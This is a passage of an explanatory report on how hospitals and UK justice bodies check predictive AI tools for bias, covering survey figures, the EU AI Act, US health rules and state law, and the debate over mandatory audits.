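The American Hospital Association regularly surveys US hospitals about their information technology. ONC, the federal office that sets standards for health software, analysed the answers in a 2025 brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic records. Those hospitals reported the following checks for bias:

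| Models checked for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most | 44% | 57% |
| Some or few | 29% | 17% |
| None, or don't know | 27% | 26% |

In 2024, 21% answered "don't know", so only about 5% said that they had checked none of their models.

A widely quoted figure of 44% seems to conflict with this. It comes from a University of Minnesota analysis of the 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes the analysis and says that fewer than half of the hospitals using these tools had evaluated them for bias. But the 44% matches the share that had checked all or most of their models, and another 29% had checked some or a few. A year later, the share checking all or most had grown to 57%, while the share checking any had barely changed. Hospitals that already did some checking had apparently extended it to more of their tools.

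The survey may still overstate how many hospitals check their tools for bias. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to allow for differences in size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had no checks to report. The questions go to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. A fifth of these people didn't know whether anyone had looked for bias, even though 74% of hospitals said that several people or committees were accountable for evaluating AI.

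The survey asks what share of their models hospitals have evaluated for bias with their own or their health system's data, and gives equal false positive rates across races as an example of what to look for. It doesn't ask which groups they compared, how many patients they had, which outcome they used or what they found. A hospital that compared a few dozen men and women would give the same answer as one that repeated the study of the health-cost algorithm. Comparing false positive rates is also a weak test, because they can differ between groups when the tool is sound and can match when the label is biased.

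The American Hospital Association's own survey doesn't support its claim that hospitals "continually assess the strengths and limitations of all AI models they use". The association made the claim to the government in *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (February 2026), which still cited the survey's 2024 round. In that round, 57% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for bias, and 71% had done so for accuracy.

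Some kinds of hospital check much less than others. These are the shares that had checked all or most of their models for bias:

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 41% | 47% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |

Independent hospitals check their tools least, and they have fallen further behind. They also use predictive AI less (37% did in 2024, against 86% of hospitals in systems), which limits the harm. But 82% of the independents that use it get at least some of it from the company that supplies their patient-record software. Paige Nong, who led the Minnesota study, told McDill that such off-the-shelf products may suit a population very different from a small rural hospital's patients. So the hospitals with the most reason to test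 a tool on their own patients may be the least likely to do it. For-profit hospitals report the most checking, perhaps because a large chain can run one check for many hospitals.

### What UK courts and tribunals publish

The best count of AI tools in the UK justice system comes from *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review that the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, commissioned from a Cambridge researcher. Sargeant found 45 tools in or close to the justice system, 27 of them live and the rest in pilots or at an earlier stage. They transcribe hearings, schedule cases, summarise documents and help advisers answer questions from the public. Sargeant found no public evaluation for 37 of the tools, including 22 of the live ones. One more had a trial under way, so 38 had no published results.

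Seven of the 45 tools had a published evaluation. Government bodies evaluated three of their own tools, academics evaluated another three, and a vendor paid for the remaining evaluation. Some organisations may have tested their tools without publishing anything, and Sargeant's count would not include those tests. The review concentrates on civil, family and administrative justice. Only three of the tools are for criminal cases, so it provides little evidence about risk scores for defendants.

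Sargeant found no UK study that measured how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose cases it handled, or whether the effects differed between groups. The evaluations mostly relied on staff reports of how much time they had saved and whether they liked the output. The charity Citizens Advice uses an assistant called Caddy to draft answers for its advisers. Caddy's developers built in a randomised trial but have published only selected results in a blog post, all about the advisers' experience. The tool has meanwhile spread to six local offices.

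Comparing accuracy by group can reveal gaps that an overall score hides, as an Australian study in Sargeant's review shows. Justice Connect, which arranges free legal help, had a model that sorted requests by area of law. Researchers scored its accuracy from 0 to 1, using a measure that counts both wrong and missed assignments. The model scored 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people. The gap persisted within single areas of law, so harder kinds of problem don't fully explain it. On employment and volunteering, where the model did best, it scored 0.91 overall and 0.57 for older people. Some of that gap could be chance, because a subgroup has fewer cases.

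Even a good evaluation goes out of date when the model behind the tool changes. Sargeant notes in the accompanying policy brief that most UK justice tools with a known model run on commercial ones such as Copilot, GPT or Claude, whose makers change them often. A court that tested its assistant in spring may be using a different model by autumn.

### What the law requires

The main legal duties differ in who must check a tool and who learns the result. Section 1557, in the table, is the anti-discrimination part of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law.

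| Rule | Who must look | At what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, data | Developer | Possible biases in training and test data | Regulators |
| EU AI Act, monitoring | Developer and user organisation | How the tool performs in use | Each other and regulators |
| EU AI Act, rights assessment | Public bodies | Likely effects on people's rights, before first use | Regulators |
| US Section 1557 | Health organisations with federal funding | Tools that use race, sex, age and similar facts | The organisation itself, unless the government investigates |
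| US software certification (repeal pending) | Developer | The tool's purpose, data and test results | Staff who use the tool |
| US First Step Act | Justice Department | PATTERN, the federal prison score | The public |

Only the last of these rules requires anyone to compare a deployed tool's errors between groups and publish the results, and it covers just one tool.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include tools that estimate whether someone will reoffend, help judges apply the law or triage emergency patients, as well as many medical devices. Developers of these systems must look for, prevent and correct biases that could endanger people, harm their rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also state what they assume their data measure. This duty applies directly to label bias, since the maker of the health-cost algorithm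 would have had to write down that it was using cost as a proxy for need.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for tools that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in courts, probation and emergency triage.
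- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Older systems outside the public sector, meaning those on the market before the relevant date, are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore go on using an unchanged tool indefinitely without the developer having to look for bias. Replacing a biased label might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties, which gives the developer a reason to leave the label alone. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, a deadline the original Act had already set. If the Act covers RisCanvi and its design doesn't change significantly, the Catalan prison service has until then to comply.

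Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk tool will have to monitor it according to the developer's instructions and report serious problems. The Act doesn't expressly require them to compare results between groups. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the system, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act. There are no outcomes to examine at that stage, so the assessment can list who might be harmed but can't measure actual harm.

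Patients and defendants have no general right to see any of these documents. National equality and human rights bodies can get them through the regulator, which must ask the developer or user for them if necessary. But the documents will include a comparison between groups only if someone made and recorded one.

European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The EU AI Act at first made an exception for finding and correcting harmful biases, but only for developers of high-risk systems. *Article 4a*, added in July, extends the exception to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. The exception applies only if less intrusive options, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The article states that this permission creates no obligation to test.

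Two of its safeguards could hinder an auditor. The organisation must not pass the sensitive data to other parties, which might exclude an independent auditor who doesn't work under its control. It must also delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Checking a year later whether the correction has lasted would require the same kind of data again.

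### US health rules

In the US, the health organisation has the duty to look for bias. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies Section 1557 to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the rule covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software. Organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

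Checking inputs would have been enough to find the race term in the kidney equation. The duty would also have covered the health-cost algorithm, because it used age and sex. But race wasn't among its inputs, so a hospital checking them would have had no reason to suspect racial bias. Finding the bias would have required an outcome audit, which the rule doesn't explicitly include in reasonable efforts.

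A federal court in Tennessee struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the others remain in force, according to a notice from HHS (2026), the US health department. It is unclear whether the department will enforce them. Shortly before the compliance deadline of 1 May 2025, the American College of Radiology reported that the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down several online compliance guides.

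Since January 2025, the software certification rule has required certified software with a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, known in the industry as a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists, among others, who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds whether it used particular demographic data. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

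The government is now withdrawing the model card requirement. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is due for publication on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that officials removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 they had proposed, but kept the plan to end the model card requirement.

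*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected saving from the whole rule, not from the change to model cards alone. Officials proposing that change argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. They may be right about doctors and nurses, who have little time to read 31 facts about an alert. But the cards were also useful to anyone choosing or auditing a tool. For example, a card stating that a "health need" score was trained on spending data would have given a careful buyer the decisive clue that the score might be biased.

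The repeal also makes the Section 1557 duty harder to meet. Hospitals must still find out which of their tools use race, sex or age, but by the end of the year developers of certified software will no longer have to tell them. In its February letter, the American Hospital Association cited both the Section 1557 duty and the rule being repealed as existing safeguards that made separate AI regulation unnecessary.

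### Disparate impact and state law

US law usually treats latent bias as "disparate impact", which means that a practice harms one group more than others without mentioning the group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The health-cost algorithm is a clear example. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its main regulations for organisations it funds, which include many police forces and courts. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but vendors that train tools on biased records seldom intend to discriminate. The federal government has therefore largely stopped pursuing the kind of discrimination that risk scores are most likely to cause.

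States can impose their own duties. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial risk scores to public inspection and testing, and bars developers from withholding them as trade secrets. Defendants there can also see the calculations behind their own scores, which Eric Loomis could not do in Wisconsin. Outsiders can therefore look for bias, but they still have to find the time and money.

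The Council on Criminal Justice's AI task force offers US criminal justice agencies a voluntary framework. The council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies it to three hypothetical uses of AI, including a tool that classifies state prisoners.

### Should audits be mandatory?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that few people have any other reason to look for bias. An organisation that finds a bias may even create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. The Dutch probation service had seven years of OXREC scores but didn't check them until inspectors arrived. The best evidence against this argument is the hospital survey, in which nearly three quarters of the hospitals using AI said they test for bias, although no federal rule specifies such a test. But those hospitals don't have to show anyone their results, and independent hospitals have hardly improved.

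Cost is the most common objection. The American Hospital Association wants monitoring to focus on the riskiest tools and not become "overly burdensome", and it warns that rural hospitals lack the staff. A more serious problem for small hospitals is that they have too few patients to detect bias reliably. In the earlier example, distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one required records on 39,200 patients, a tenth of them from the smaller group. A 25-bed hospital that is always full and whose patients stay four days on average admits about 2,280 people a year. It would need 17 years to collect enough records for one comparison, and the vendor would have replaced the tool by then. If the law required every hospital to do its own audit, most small ones would report "no significant difference" whether or not the tool was biased.

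That is a good argument against putting the duty on each hospital, but a poor one against having a duty at all. A vendor can pool patients from many hospitals, as the maker of the health-cost algorithm did with 3.7 million people after researchers told it what to look for. The hospital association also wants vendors to answer for the tools they sell, with standards for measuring performance after the sale. But vendors tend to test a model against the label they chose, as Epic did with sepsis. Somebody outside the company would need to choose the label used for testing, or at least be able to try another.

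Privacy is a more serious objection in Europe, where many organisations don't record ethnicity. A file that links people's ethnicity to their health or criminal record could do great harm if it leaked or if a future government misused it. In January 2026, the EU's two main data protection bodies accepted that organisations may need such data to find bias, but wanted its use permitted only narrowly and where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. Article 4a broadly follows that advice. Without such data, an organisation can't find out whether its tool is fair, so protecting people's privacy by not recording their ethnicity can leave a bias against them in place.

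Critics also fear that a compulsory audit can become a form that a consultant fills in, and that a biased tool may be harder to challenge once it has a certificate. These fears have some basis. An audit that compared the health-cost algorithm's predictions with actual costs would have passed it, and Sargeant warns that internal and vendor-led evaluations may reflect selective reporting. Requiring publication seems to help, since a result is harder to hide when the law requires both the comparison and its release. Under the First Step Act, for example, the Justice Department's own reviews have reported PATTERN's overprediction.

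Two British proposals would move the checking of tools to a central body. Northumbria University researchers, who mapped AI across criminal justice in England and Wales, recommend independent national evaluation of tools beyond facial recognition. JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* calls for a body that sets mandatory standards and helps police forces test tools against them, much as a regulator already does for forensic science. One national test of a tool that 40 forces use would cost far less than 40 local tests and would draw on more cases. It could still miss a fault in one force's installation, such as the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation software, so forces would still need local checks.

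Where no law requires checks, buyers can demand them through contracts. Runquist, writing for the leaders of US health systems as federal requirements were narrowing, offers a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, model contract clauses and a lighter version for small hospitals. A system with dozens of hospitals can refuse to sign until the vendor provides its results by race and sex. An independent hospital that depends on one company for all its patient records has much less power to insist.
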